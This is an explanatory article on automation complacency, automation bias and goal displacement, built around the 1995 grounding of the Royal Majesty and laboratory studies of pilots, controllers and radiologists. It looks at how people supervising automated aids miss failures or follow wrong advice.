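# Automation complacency and goal displacement: how people lose track of what their tools are for

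## What does it mean to lose track of what a tool is for?

Automation complacency is the tendency of people who supervise a machine to check it less than the situation warrants, so that they miss its failures or notice them late. Goal displacement occurs when people come to pursue a means, such as a rule, procedure or measure, instead of its purpose. Psychologists have run experiments on complacency since the late 1980s, while goal displacement is an older idea from the sociology of organisations. Both involve losing track of what a tool is for, but in different ways, as a shipping accident from 1995 helps to show.

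### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the night of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran aground on a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers believed the ship was 17 miles away, in the deep-water lanes that lead to Boston. No one was killed or injured, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), reconstructed the voyage from logs, testimony and equipment tests.

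An autopilot kept the ship on a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the GPS antenna cable separated at its connector. Without a satellite signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which calculated the ship's position from its last known position, its heading and its speed, but did not correct for wind or current. A steady wind from the east-northeast pushed the ship west-southwest, and the error grew for the rest of the voyage, roughly 34 hours.

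The receiver gave only a weak signal of the change. It chirped for one second, then showed the small letters SOL and DR (for "solution" and "dead reckoning") on a 3-inch-high screen in the chart room, behind the officers' console. It also had a switch for a louder external alarm, but the installer had left it unconnected. The receiver flagged its data as invalid, but the autopilot came from another manufacturer, whose designers had not programmed it to read that flag. They had expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blanks or a position that stopped changing.

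As a safeguard, the autopilot kept a separate estimate of the ship's position by dead reckoning, and a loud alarm would sound if that estimate and the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres. But once the GPS receiver was also dead reckoning, from the same compass and speed log, the two estimates stayed practically identical all the way to the shoal.

That left the officers, who had several other ways to notice the error. The ship carried Loran-C, a land-based radio navigation system, which showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared it with the GPS at 17:00 and 18:00 and that the two positions were about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with an error that must have been many miles by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was making deliberate cross-checks. The depth alarm could have warned the bridge as much as 40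 minutes before the grounding, but it was set to 0 metres, the harbour setting, instead of the usual 3 metres at sea.

At about 18:45 the chief officer picked up a radar target where he expected the first buoy of the Boston lanes. It was probably another buoy, which marked a wreck well to the west. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it, but he did not think he needed to, because the GPS and the radar map were consistent with his identification. The second officer, who took over at 20:00, never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had. He later testified that he did so because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported high red lights to port, where no such lights belonged, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action. His radar was on its 6-mile range. When the ship lurched, the master ran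 to the bridge, switched on the other radar at 12 miles, and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles off.

The officers did carry out one check. The master required them to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, and the chart shows that they did. But they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the plotted positions were bound to match the electronic map, and the plotting verified nothing.

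The NTSB listed four factors in the probable cause: the watch officers' over-reliance on the automated bridge, the cruise line's failure to train them for it, flaws in the system's design and operating procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues he had. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* objected that this finding dwelt on automation "to the virtual exclusion of basics". That is only partly fair, because the NTSB also found that ordinary good watchkeeping near land would have prevented the grounding, and it included the second officer's inaction in the probable cause. Still, theories of automation do not fully explain why the second officer told the master he had seen a buoy when he had not.

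The problem has outlasted 1990s equipment. The Maritime Executive's *Overreliance on GPS Nearly Caused Grounding in Great Barrier Reef* (2024) describes how a faulty GPS unit brought the bulk carrier Rosco Poplar close to a reef in May 2022. A marine pilot, a local navigator who guides ships through difficult waters, averted the grounding at the last minute.

### Three ways to go wrong

People can lose track of what a tool is for in three ways, which have different remedies. They may not notice that the machine has failed, they may accept wrong output, or they may pursue the wrong goal with a machine that works as designed. Saying only that they trusted the machine too much obscures these differences.

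The Royal Majesty is a clear example of an unnoticed failure. Three watch officers in turn read coordinates off a small screen and apparently did not take in the letters marking the coordinates as unreliable. All three testified that they knew what the letters meant.

It is a little less certain that the ship also shows people accepting wrong output. The NTSB thought it did, describing the officers as "sailing the map display" and finding that both the chief officer and the second officer had let the map outweigh other evidence. The chief officer fits that description well, since he settled a doubtful sighting of the buoy by looking at the display. But it is unclear from the second officer's testimony whether he weighed the red lights against the map and sided with the map, or hardly thought about the lights.

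A later accident separates the two failures more clearly. The cruise ship Radiance of the Seas struck a pier in Alaska while its crew were docking with an electronic chart that showed the pier inaccurately. The NTSB found that the crew relied on the chart alone, although they had radars and cameras available. Because the error was in the chart data, there was no loss of signal for the crew to notice. They needed a reason to doubt a chart that looked clear, and they needed to look at the pier itself.

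An invented example shows how people can come to pursue the wrong goal. Suppose a ferry company serves a small island, and the ferry's purpose is to get islanders to jobs and hospital appointments on the mainland. The company installs a dispatch system that closes the boarding gates and clears each boat to sail. It judges the system by the share of boats that leave within two minutes of the timetable, which is easy to count. That share rises from 80 to 98 per cent, but when the bus from the far side of the island runs late, the boat now leaves without its passengers. At first managers ask about those passengers at the monthly meeting, but after a couple of years they ask only about the share of boats that leave on time.

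A dispatcher who watched this system constantly would find nothing wrong with it. The clock is accurate, the gates close when they should, and the punctuality figure is correct. A second position receiver with a proper alarm might well have saved the Royal Majesty, but redundancy in the dispatch system would not get any more islanders onto the boat; that requires someone to ask what the timetable is for.

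### Supervisory control and the degree of automation

The officers of the Royal Majesty were doing supervisory control, in which a machine carries out the task and a person monitors it and steps in when needed. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, a study of people doing such work, describes a change from active controller to passive supervisor of a system that very rarely fails. The person seldom has to intervene, but those interventions matter a great deal. The autopilot's manufacturer had already warned in the system's manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing equipment that worked faultlessly, and had proposed automating the overseeing too as the next stage of development.

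How much a person has to supervise depends on how much the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gave designers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divided a task into four stages, roughly the steps a person would follow to take in a situation and respond to it. The same stages can describe the work on the Royal Majesty's bridge.

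| Stage | What it involves | On the Royal Majesty |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Sensing and collecting data | GPS receiver, compass and speed log; also radar and human lookouts |
| Information analysis | Combining data into a picture of the situation | The autopilot estimated the ship's position, and the radar display showed it on a map |
| Decision and action selection | Choosing what to do | The autopilot worked out course corrections; officers could switch it to another mode or steer by hand |
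| Action implementation | Doing it | The autopilot steered the ship |

Each stage can be automated to a different level. At the decision stage, for example, a machine may offer no help, suggest one option, act unless a person objects, or act without notifying anyone. The degree of automation is how much of the whole task the machine does, from gathering information to choosing and carrying out the action. On the Royal Majesty it was high. The officers were left to check that the equipment was working and that the ship was where the map showed it, and they relied on the equipment's own readings for both checks.

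Parasuraman and his co-authors stressed that automation changes what people do and does not simply reduce their work. The stages in their scheme are still a good vocabulary for describing what a machine has taken over, but they should not be read as a law that predicts how well people will then perform. Jamieson and Skraaning, who draw on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, report that human factors models have been of little use in predicting performance in that setting.

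### Complacency and automation bias

Researchers use "complacency" to mean a pattern of behaviour rather than a fault of character. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, found that definitions vary but generally share three elements: a person is monitoring an automated system, they monitor it less often than some standard requires, and performance suffers as a result.

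The third element is disputed. Some researchers hold that one can infer complacency only when an error has occurred. Merritt and colleagues find this somewhat circular, since it defines the behaviour partly by the result it is supposed to explain. By this standard, two crews who neglected their instruments equally would also differ in complacency if only one had a loose cable. The alternative is to compare how often people check with how often they ideally should, which avoids the circularity but requires someone to define the ideal.

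On the Royal Majesty, a company circular required officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes, and the master asked for a plot every hour. Neither rule required a second source. An officer could have followed either one using only GPS coordinates, without learning whether they were right, so counting the checks would not have revealed the problem. A usable standard has to cover what people check against as well as how often.

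The NTSB suggested that the officers may have thought a second source unnecessary because the GPS had been reliable for three and a half years. This fits the experiments in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, in which people caught fewer failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant. The crew had also learned to rely on the wrong signal. In earlier episodes of bad GPS data, the letters SOL and DR had appeared along with the autopilot's loud alarm, and the officers had come to wait for the alarm, which never sounded on this voyage.

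Automation bias is the use of a machine's output as a substitute for seeking and weighing other evidence. It leads to two sorts of mistake. An omission error is a failure to act because the machine gave no alert, as when the officers took the silence of the position alarm to mean that all was well. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice, and the docking of the Radiance of the Seas comes close to a pure example. (Usage is not uniform: Merritt and colleagues apply "omission" to a failure to act on an accurate signal, which would take in the unread letters on the GPS screen.)

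Complacency and automation bias are hard to distinguish in practice, because an officer who stops looking out of the window also stops collecting evidence that might contradict the map. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental work on both, treats them as overlapping phenomena in which attention is central. Over-reliance, which means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong, is the general term for both.

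### Goal displacement and proxy measures

None of these terms fits the ferry company, because its staff were attentive and its machine was accurate. Its problem was goal displacement, which the sociologist Robert Merton described when writing about officials and their regulations. People start by following a rule because it serves some purpose and end up following it for its own sake, so that "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value." This can happen without a machine. A ferry company that had cared only about punctuality from its first day would be pursuing the wrong goal, but this wouldn't be goal displacement because it never had a different one.

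The purpose often gives way to a proxy, a countable measure that stands in for something hard to measure. Punctual departures, for example, stood in for islanders reaching the mainland. Proxies are not wrong in themselves, and large organisations can hardly do without them. They become a problem when people keep following them after they have diverged from the purpose.

The hourly plot is the nearest thing to this on the Royal Majesty. Navigators plot a position to check whether the ship is where it should be, and the officers kept plotting after the plots had stopped showing them that. They wanted to get to Boston and thought the plot was helping, so a misunderstanding of the check is enough to explain what they did. Although the plot looks like a procedure that outlived its purpose, the NTSB did not describe it in those terms, and nothing in its account suggests that the officers valued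 it for its own sake.

The resemblance is still notable because the two ideas developed separately. Psychologists typically study complacency by seating people at a simulator, varying the machine's reliability and counting the failures they catch. Sociologists study goal displacement mainly through the histories of organisations, where the change may take years. Either can occur without the other. The Royal Majesty's crew neglected their instruments but kept their destination in mind, and the ferry dispatcher could watch every departure with perfect attention while the company forgot its passengers. Complacency might lead to goal displacement, because people who stop looking past the display have fewer chances to notice that the figure on it no longer reflects what they wanted, but the resemblance between the two ideas is not evidence that this happens.

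## Why do people stop watching automation that usually works?

The officers on the Royal Majesty had a receiver that had worked for years, other duties, and a warning too small to attract attention. No one can tell from the accident alone which of these mattered most, but experimenters can vary them one at a time. Their results point mainly to the other duties. People catch most of a machine's failures when watching it is their only task, at least for an hour or two, but far fewer when they also have other work.

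### Three tasks at once

Most later work builds on an experiment that Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published in 1993 as *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people each completed four 30-minute sessions of a simplified flight simulation on a personal computer. They simultaneously steered by hand to keep a marker on target, managed the fuel and monitored engine gauges. An automated routine also monitored the gauges and dealt with most malfunctions, but participants had to notice and respond to any it missed.

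The researchers varied the share of malfunctions that the routine detected. For some participants this share stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, and for others it switched between high and low every 10 minutes. Participants with the changing routine caught 82 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 33 per cent for participants with the constant routine. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes, so people became inattentive while using the system.

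In a second experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges, without also steering or managing fuel. They caught about 97 per cent of the failures, whether the routine's reliability was constant or changing.

The 82 and 33 per cent figures compare automation whose reliability changed with automation whose reliability stayed constant. The constant group included people whose automation was consistently poor, so the figures don't compare a poor machine with a good one. The level of reliability seems to matter too. In another experiment in 1993, May and colleagues varied it and found that people caught more failures when the automation failed more often. Even with unreliable automation, though, they caught fewer than people who monitored by hand.

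When monitoring was their only task, people caught nearly everything, even though the gauges were just as dull and the automated routine just as dependable. Within a session of this length, dull displays and a dependable machine produced the lapse only when other work competed for the same person's attention.

### An earlier null result

Four years earlier, Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had looked for a similar effect and mostly failed to find it. They worked for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which was planning to automate much of air traffic control. It expected controllers to catch whatever the computers missed, but nobody knew whether they could.

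Forty students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours, with 16 aircraft moving along two flight paths. Their hardest job was to spot two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path, which meant comparing numbers all over the screen. Half the students had a computer aid that announced such pairs. It announced 22 of the 24 pairs that occurred, but missed one in the first half-hour and one near the end. Thackray and Touchstone expected the aided students to rely on the aid and do worse on those two pairs than the students without it. Each group of 20 students had 40 chances to catch a missed pair. The aided students caught 35 and the unaided students caught 36.

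When the aid first failed, aided students took an average of 28.2 seconds to notice the pair, and unaided students took 14.1. Later in the session the gap almost closed, to 26.0 seconds against 23.9, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Thackray and Touchstone had predicted that it would widen. Most of the change came from the unaided students, who got slower as two hours of comparing altitudes wore them out. Across all the pairs they had to find, their average time rose from 19.8 seconds in the first hour to 30.4 in the second.

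Thackray and Touchstone attributed their result to motivation. They had told the aided students that acting as a backup to the computer was an important part of the task, and students in their laboratory tended to take such instructions seriously. The two groups also rated their own effort and attentiveness similarly. Thackray and Touchstone warned against applying the result to real systems, which would fail much less often and which controllers would supervise for far longer.

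The 1993 experiments suggest another explanation, which is that the students had no separate task to draw their attention away. They also had to report broken altitude sensors, each marked by a row of three Xs, but these appeared in the same blocks of text they were already scanning for matching altitudes. Their situation was therefore closer to the condition in which people caught 97 per cent of failures than to the one in which they caught 33 per cent. The student study was also small. With two failures per person, it could have revealed a collapse in detection, but it could easily have missed a drop of five or ten percentage points.

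### Rare failures and trained operators

Neither experiment closely resembled real work. The students in the 1989 experiment had no training in air traffic control, and the engine monitor in the 1993 one failed far more often than anyone would tolerate in a real cockpit.

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made failures rarer by having the automation fail only once, early or late in a session. People doing several tasks were again more likely to miss the failure than people who only watched the engine gauges, and they missed it more often when it came late. This is a harsher test than the original, because each failure a participant catches is a reminder that the machine needs watching. It is also closer to what happened off Nantucket, where the officers had one antenna failure to notice. But each participant supplies only one hit or miss, so estimating a detection rate precisely takes many participants.

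Training does not seem to remove the problem. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. While the aid worked, the controllers performed better and had a lighter mental workload. But when the aid missed a conflict, they were less likely to catch it than when they worked with no aid. Thackray and Touchstone had expected to see this in their students. Eye tracking showed that the controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less.

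Airline pilots also change where they look when automation takes over. In *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, Jarvis measured how long each member of a two-pilot crew looked at the main instruments. These included the attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is level, climbing or banking, and the horizontal situation indicator, used for navigation.

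| Average viewing time | Autopilot off | Autopilot on |
|---|---|---|
| Flying pilot, attitude indicator | 212.8 s | 47.8 s |
| Monitoring pilot, attitude indicator | 58.5 s | 39.8 s |
| Flying pilot, navigation display | 18.0 s | 52.5 s |
| Monitoring pilot, navigation display | 36.4 s | 50.5 s |

A pilot steering by hand has to look at the attitude indicator almost constantly, but one using an autopilot doesn't, so the flying pilot's change is not a lapse in itself. It is more worrying that the monitoring pilot also looked at the indicator less when the flying pilot did, because airlines put two people in the cockpit partly so that one can catch what the other misses. Jarvis suggests that some accidents which investigators have attributed to "inadequate" monitoring may really have involved two pilots monitoring the same things.

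### Looking without noticing

Where people look, as measured by eye tracking, doesn't fully explain why they miss failures. In the original arrangement, participants who were busy steering had to glance away to see the engine gauges. Duley and colleagues (1997) laid the gauges on top of the steering display, and participants still missed the failures even though they could hardly steer without looking at the gauges.

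This fits the Royal Majesty case fairly well. Its officers looked at the GPS screen every hour but apparently did not take in its warning, and there is no evidence that looking more often would have helped.

The attention account in Parasuraman and Manzey's review covers both kinds of lapse. A person with several tasks cannot attend fully to all of them. Neglecting a manual task quickly causes problems, since a marker that nobody steers drifts off target within seconds. The automated task usually carries on without help, so skipping a check tends to have no consequences. Over time the person gives more attention to the manual work, without having to decide that the machine no longer needs checking. They may look at the automated display less often, or look just as often but take in less of what it shows.

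Ordinary learning may be enough to produce this pattern. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) uses a neural network to simulate an operator. The simulation reproduced the basic effect, the benefit of changing reliability, the influence of task complexity, and the recovery that follows when control periodically returns to the operator. Fitting known results is weaker evidence than predicting new ones, but the simulation does show that the main findings can be explained without assuming that operators are lazy or overconfident.

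Mind wandering, like other work, can take attention away from automation. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, studied this in people supervising a machine. Sixteen staff of the French aerospace laboratory ONERA watched an autopilot steer a simulated drone around obstacles, in two sessions of about 50 minutes on separate days. The autopilot chose the wrong side in 40 per cent of its manoeuvres on one day and 7 per cent on the other. About every two minutes, a question appeared on a second screen asking what the participant had just been thinking about.

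Participants reported thinking about something unrelated to the task in 30 per cent of their answers in the first 10 minutes and 47 per cent in the last 10. During these episodes they rated the work as less demanding and their pupils were smaller, which the researchers took as signs of disengagement. So even a person with no second task may not stay attentive indefinitely, and we probably should not assume that the 97 per cent detection rate from 1993 would hold for a whole night watch.

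Gouraud and colleagues had also predicted that participants' minds would wander more when the autopilot was more reliable, because they would trust it more. Participants did trust the more reliable autopilot more, but their minds wandered about as often with either one. This is some evidence against the common idea that people stop watching a machine because they have come to trust it. It is not decisive, because the study had only 16 participants and both versions of the task required them to click a button twice for every manoeuvre, which may have kept them equally busy.

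Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, did find that people who reported more trust in a system tended to monitor it less effectively. Overall, though, the evidence that stated trust governs how closely people watch is thin and mixed. We might expect a loose connection, because stated trust is an opinion of the machine, while the amount of checking also depends on what else the person has to do. In the 1993 experiments, people detected nearly all the failures when they had no other tasks, even though the automation was no less reliable. A supervisor who wants to know whether an operator is checking a system would learn more by recording the checks than by asking how much the operator trusts it.

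### How often should a person look?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a detection rate of 33 per cent shows that people missed failures, but not that they looked at the gauges too seldom. They argued that monitoring is complacent only if it is less frequent than an ideal observer's would be, given everything else that observer has to watch. Looking more often than the ideal is also a mistake, which Moray called scepticism. He called monitoring at the ideal rate "eutactic", meaning well ordered.

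The idea of an ideal rate comes from research on how people read instruments. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) repeated and extended an experiment by John Senders in which five people watched a bank of six dials. Senders found that the number of glances at a dial rose linearly with its pointer's bandwidth, which is the highest frequency at which the pointer fluctuates. This is sensible because, in signal theory, an observer can follow a signal by sampling it at a little over twice its bandwidth. If a pointer's fastest fluctuation takes 20 seconds, looking slightly more often than every 10 seconds is enough, and looking every second would take attention away from faster dials. By the same reasoning, an observer needs to look only rarely at a dial that automation holds steady.

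But an observer who looks at a sensible rate will miss some brief faults. Suppose a fault stays visible for 10 seconds, and an operator with several displays to watch glances at the gauges every 30 seconds. She will catch a third of the faults, however alert she is. She could catch all of them by looking every 10 seconds, but she would have less time for her other tasks. Whether she should look more often depends on how much harm the missed faults would do and how important the other tasks are, so a low detection rate alone doesn't show that she is looking too rarely.

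Moray and Inagaki also questioned whether operators are to blame, writing that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance). If a designer gives one person more displays than anyone could watch, that person will inevitably miss things.

Applying their standard requires working out the ideal rate. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to do this for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention, calculated which had the lowest, and compared it with data on how people had behaved.

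Bagheri and Jamieson's results give some support to both sides. In their model, the best way to divide attention was the same however reliable the automation was, so the rarity of failures did not justify watching it less. People whose automation was constantly and highly reliable also scored worse on monitoring in the model than other participants. This looks like complacency by Moray and Inagaki's own definition. However, these people's monitoring became more efficient over time, and it should have become less efficient if growing trust in the automation had caused the problem. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not fit as an explanation for the poor monitoring.

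That conclusion goes a little far, because people were still below the ideal rate even as they approached it. Their improvement does count against the idea that experience with a reliable machine steadily wears down vigilance, and it suggests that they were still learning how to divide their attention. The model also covers only one laboratory task, for which the researchers could put values on the consequences. Ships' officers have no such values to work from, so outside the laboratory the ideal rate is usually a matter of judgement.

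### Is complacency just a label?

A more basic objection is that "complacency" explains nothing. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used it as their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion that researchers treat as a scientific explanation. They complained that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking behaviour down into things researchers can measure. This can lead to the circular reasoning that Merritt and colleagues object to, in which an error is the only evidence for its supposed cause. Dekker and Hollnagel also argued that evidence can hardly refute folk models, and that people apply them to situations they were never intended for.

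Aerossurance quotes a definition from a 1981 paper by Earl Wiener that traces complacency to "the very things that should prevent accidents", such as experience, training and knowledge. An investigator using that definition can find complacency in a highly knowledgeable crew as well as in one that knew too little. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed accidents and near misses among track workers back to 2005 and found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75 per cent of cases, more than any other factor.

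In one near miss that the Branch examined, near Doncaster in May 2015, a team walked back from their work site along a line while trains were running, and nothing happened. After lunch they walked along it again, still without having the line closed, and a train nearly hit them. All of them agreed that complacency had played a part. But they were not supervising a machine, and what happened is easy to describe without that word. They took a risk once, got away with it, and judged it smaller the next time. The safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones has proposed that investigators describe such cases in terms of how people perceive and tolerate risk. Investigators would then at least have to ask whether the workers failed to see the danger or saw it and accepted it.

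Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens answered the wider criticism in 2008. They defended the concepts of trust in automation and mental workload, among others, arguing that researchers had measured them in many experiments and used them to make predictions that could have proved wrong. The same defence applies to research on complacency. In the 1993 experiments, the investigators set the conditions first and then counted the failures that people caught, rather than inferring a state of mind from an accident. The results could have contradicted the expected effect, as results in 1989 largely did.

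The criticism therefore applies much more strongly to accident reports than to experiments. An experimenter who describes people as complacent can point to a comparison group that caught more failures. An accident investigator seldom has one, and without other evidence, such as a record of what the crew looked at and what else they were doing, an investigator who calls the crew complacent is only saying that they missed a warning.

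### When is a check worth making?

Moray and Inagaki's argument depends on costs, which a calculation with invented figures can illustrate. Suppose that checking a machine's output costs $1, a check catches 80 per cent of errors, and each uncaught error costs $500. If the machine makes an error in a proportion *p* of cases, each check saves an average of *p* × 0.8 × $500, or $400*p*. Checking is therefore worthwhile when the error rate is above 1/400, or 0.25 per cent.

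Now suppose the machine makes an error once in a thousand cases. A check still costs 1 but saves only 0.4 on average, so a person who checks every output loses more than they gain. If an error also harms other people and the full loss is 5,000, checking every output is worthwhile when everyone's losses are counted.

| Loss from an uncaught error | Average saving per check at an error rate of 0.1% | Error rate above which a check pays |
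|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.4 | 0.25% |
| 5,000 | 4 | 0.025% |

In general, a check is worth doing when the error rate exceeds *c* / (*qL*), where *c* is the cost of the check, *q* is the share of errors it catches and *L* is the loss from an error. Each of these can be hard to judge.

Checking the automation takes attention that a person could use for something else. When the participants in the 1993 study had only the gauges to watch, they gave up almost nothing by taking an extra look, so it made sense to look all the time. When they also had to steer and manage fuel, each look took attention away from those tasks. If people weigh checks against other uses of their attention, they should behave roughly as the attention account predicts, although people whose attention drifts need not be weighing anything.

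The share of errors that a check catches, *q*, can be much lower than it seems. The Royal Majesty's hourly plot relied on the GPS itself, so its *q* for GPS errors was zero, and the plot was not worthwhile as a check on the GPS no matter how often such errors occurred. A comparison with Loran-C would have taken a little more effort, but its *q* would have been well above zero.

People can't easily learn an error rate from experience when errors are rare. As a rule of thumb, someone who has seen no errors in *n* cases can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. That level of confidence takes about 1,200 error-free cases for a rate below 0.25 per cent, and about 12,000 for a rate below 0.025 per cent. A case counts only if an error in it would have been discovered, so a person who has stopped checking may pass thousands of outputs and learn very little about how many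 were wrong. Even a long and well-documented record covers only the machine's usual condition, which can change quickly, for example if a ship's antenna cable comes loose within an hour of leaving port.

The loss from an error may not fall on the person doing the checking. An officer on watch has the tedious job of taking a second position, but everyone aboard shares the risk of running aground. If he counts only his own losses, he may be right that the check is not worth making. But a shipping line employs watch officers to protect everyone on the ship, so he should count their losses too, and he is then at fault for skipping the check. A clerk whose mistakes cause an hour of rework in her own office may be right to count only her own losses, and checking every entry would waste her time.

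The fault can also lie with the employer. Suppose a company gives the officer so many other duties that the burden of each check rises from 1 unit to 20. If the loss is still 5,000, a check is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 0.5 per cent. With a machine that errs once in a thousand cases, skipping the check is a sensible use of the officer's time, and the passengers would be safer if the company took away some of his other duties.

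## Why do people follow a machine's advice against other evidence?

Most of the machines in the monitoring experiments failed by giving no alert. A machine that gives advice can also recommend the wrong action, and people often take that action even when a reliable instrument on the same screen contradicts it. They seem to do this mainly because they never check the instrument, though some may check it and follow the machine's advice anyway. Still, advice that is usually right tends to make people more accurate overall, while also causing mistakes they would not have made alone.

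### Engine fires in the simulator

Kathleen Mosier, Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani gave an early demonstration in *Electronic Checklists* (1992). Airline crews in a simulator responded to signs of an engine fire. Some used a traditional paper checklist, and others used an electronic one that sensed the state of the aircraft and recommended what to do. The electronic checklist recommended shutting down the wrong engine, and 75 per cent of the crews using it did so. Of the crews using paper, 25 per cent shut down the same engine, so the situation misled some crews even without a computer's advice. The crews with the electronic checklist also discussed less information before they decided.

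A later study, *Automation Bias* by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested how professional pilots responded to a false alarm. The pilots were used to cockpits with computer screens in place of dials. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), they flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco after the researchers reminded them that five other indicators would help them recognise a real engine fire. During the flight, the alerting system announced a fire that the other indicators did not confirm. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

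Of these pilots, 67 per cent recalled at least one confirming indication that had never appeared. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this "phantom memory" and suggests that experience can make it worse, because experienced pilots tend to see what they expect. The pilots may have misread the instruments during the flight, or they may have filled in the missing signs later to make sense of what they had done. The study cannot show which happened, but either is a problem for accident investigators, who often have to rely on a crew's memory of what it checked.

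The false-alarm study had no group of pilots flying without the alerting system, so it could not show how much the system itself contributed. A laboratory experiment with students made this kind of comparison.

### What an imperfect aid adds and costs

Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published the experiment in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?*. Eighty students steered a simple flight simulator with a joystick, watched gauges for readings in the red zone and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The researchers told everyone that the gauges and map were always right, and warned the aided group that the aid could make mistakes.

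There were 100 events over eight short flights. The aid failed to mention six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on this and four related studies, aided students missed on average 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), while unaided students missed 0.18 (3 per cent). Aided students followed the wrong instructions 65 per cent of the time, although the correct information was on the same screen.

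Aviation Today's article presented these results as a warning about modern cockpits. It left out the fact that the aided students did better overall.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events on which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The middle row is the last row minus the first. The aid raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points on the events it got right, a gain of about 11 correct responses, and lowered it by about 52 points on the others, a loss of about 6. If people kept responding to the aid in the same way, it would stop being useful once it failed on more than about one event in five.

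That calculation counts every event equally, which is reasonable for button presses in a laboratory. In an aircraft, the 11 gains might be avoiding slightly late radio calls, and one of the 6 losses might be shutting down a healthy engine. An average improvement is a poor basis for judging whether an aid is safe unless the errors it prevents are about as serious as the ones it causes.

### Wrong advice does more damage than missing advice

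The students followed wrong instructions more often than they missed unannounced events, but the two rates come from different events and measure different things. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) offers a cleaner comparison. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process plant with an aid that was right on every trial until it failed without warning. The advice disappeared for one group and was wrong for another. A control group never had an aid.

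While the aid worked, people diagnosed faults faster and more accurately, with a lower workload. Losing the advice slowed them down and made them somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced their accuracy much more. This is roughly what we would expect if people depend on the aid to search for them. When the advice disappears, they know they have no answer and can start looking for one, but a wrong answer gives them no reason to look.

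The form of the advice also matters. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001) studied how pilots handle ice on an aircraft. Ice can make the aircraft stall, and the right response depends on whether it is on the wing or the tail. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a display showing where the ice was, and nine had a display telling them what to do about it. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but when they were inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially if the display gave commands. A pilot who is told only that there is ice on the tail still has to work out the response, and while doing so may notice that the aircraft is not behaving as if the tail were iced. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that designers display status rather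 than commands unless they can guarantee that the aid is reliable.

### Radiologists and computer-marked mammograms

Evidence from medicine is more mixed. Computer-aided detection systems for breast screening mark suspicious areas on a mammogram for a specialist to examine. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Eugenio Alberdi, Andrey Povyakalo and colleagues asked 20 specialists to read 60 cases with such a system. Half the cases contained cancer, and the researchers deliberately included unusually many cancers that the system had not marked correctly. Nineteen other specialists then read the same cases without the computer.

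The specialists with the computer found fewer cancers than those working alone. The gap was widest for cancers that the system had not marked at all. Specialists with the computer caught 21 per cent of these, and those working alone caught 46 per cent. The specialists with the computer seem to have assumed that unmarked areas were healthy, which is the same kind of omission error as the students' missed events.

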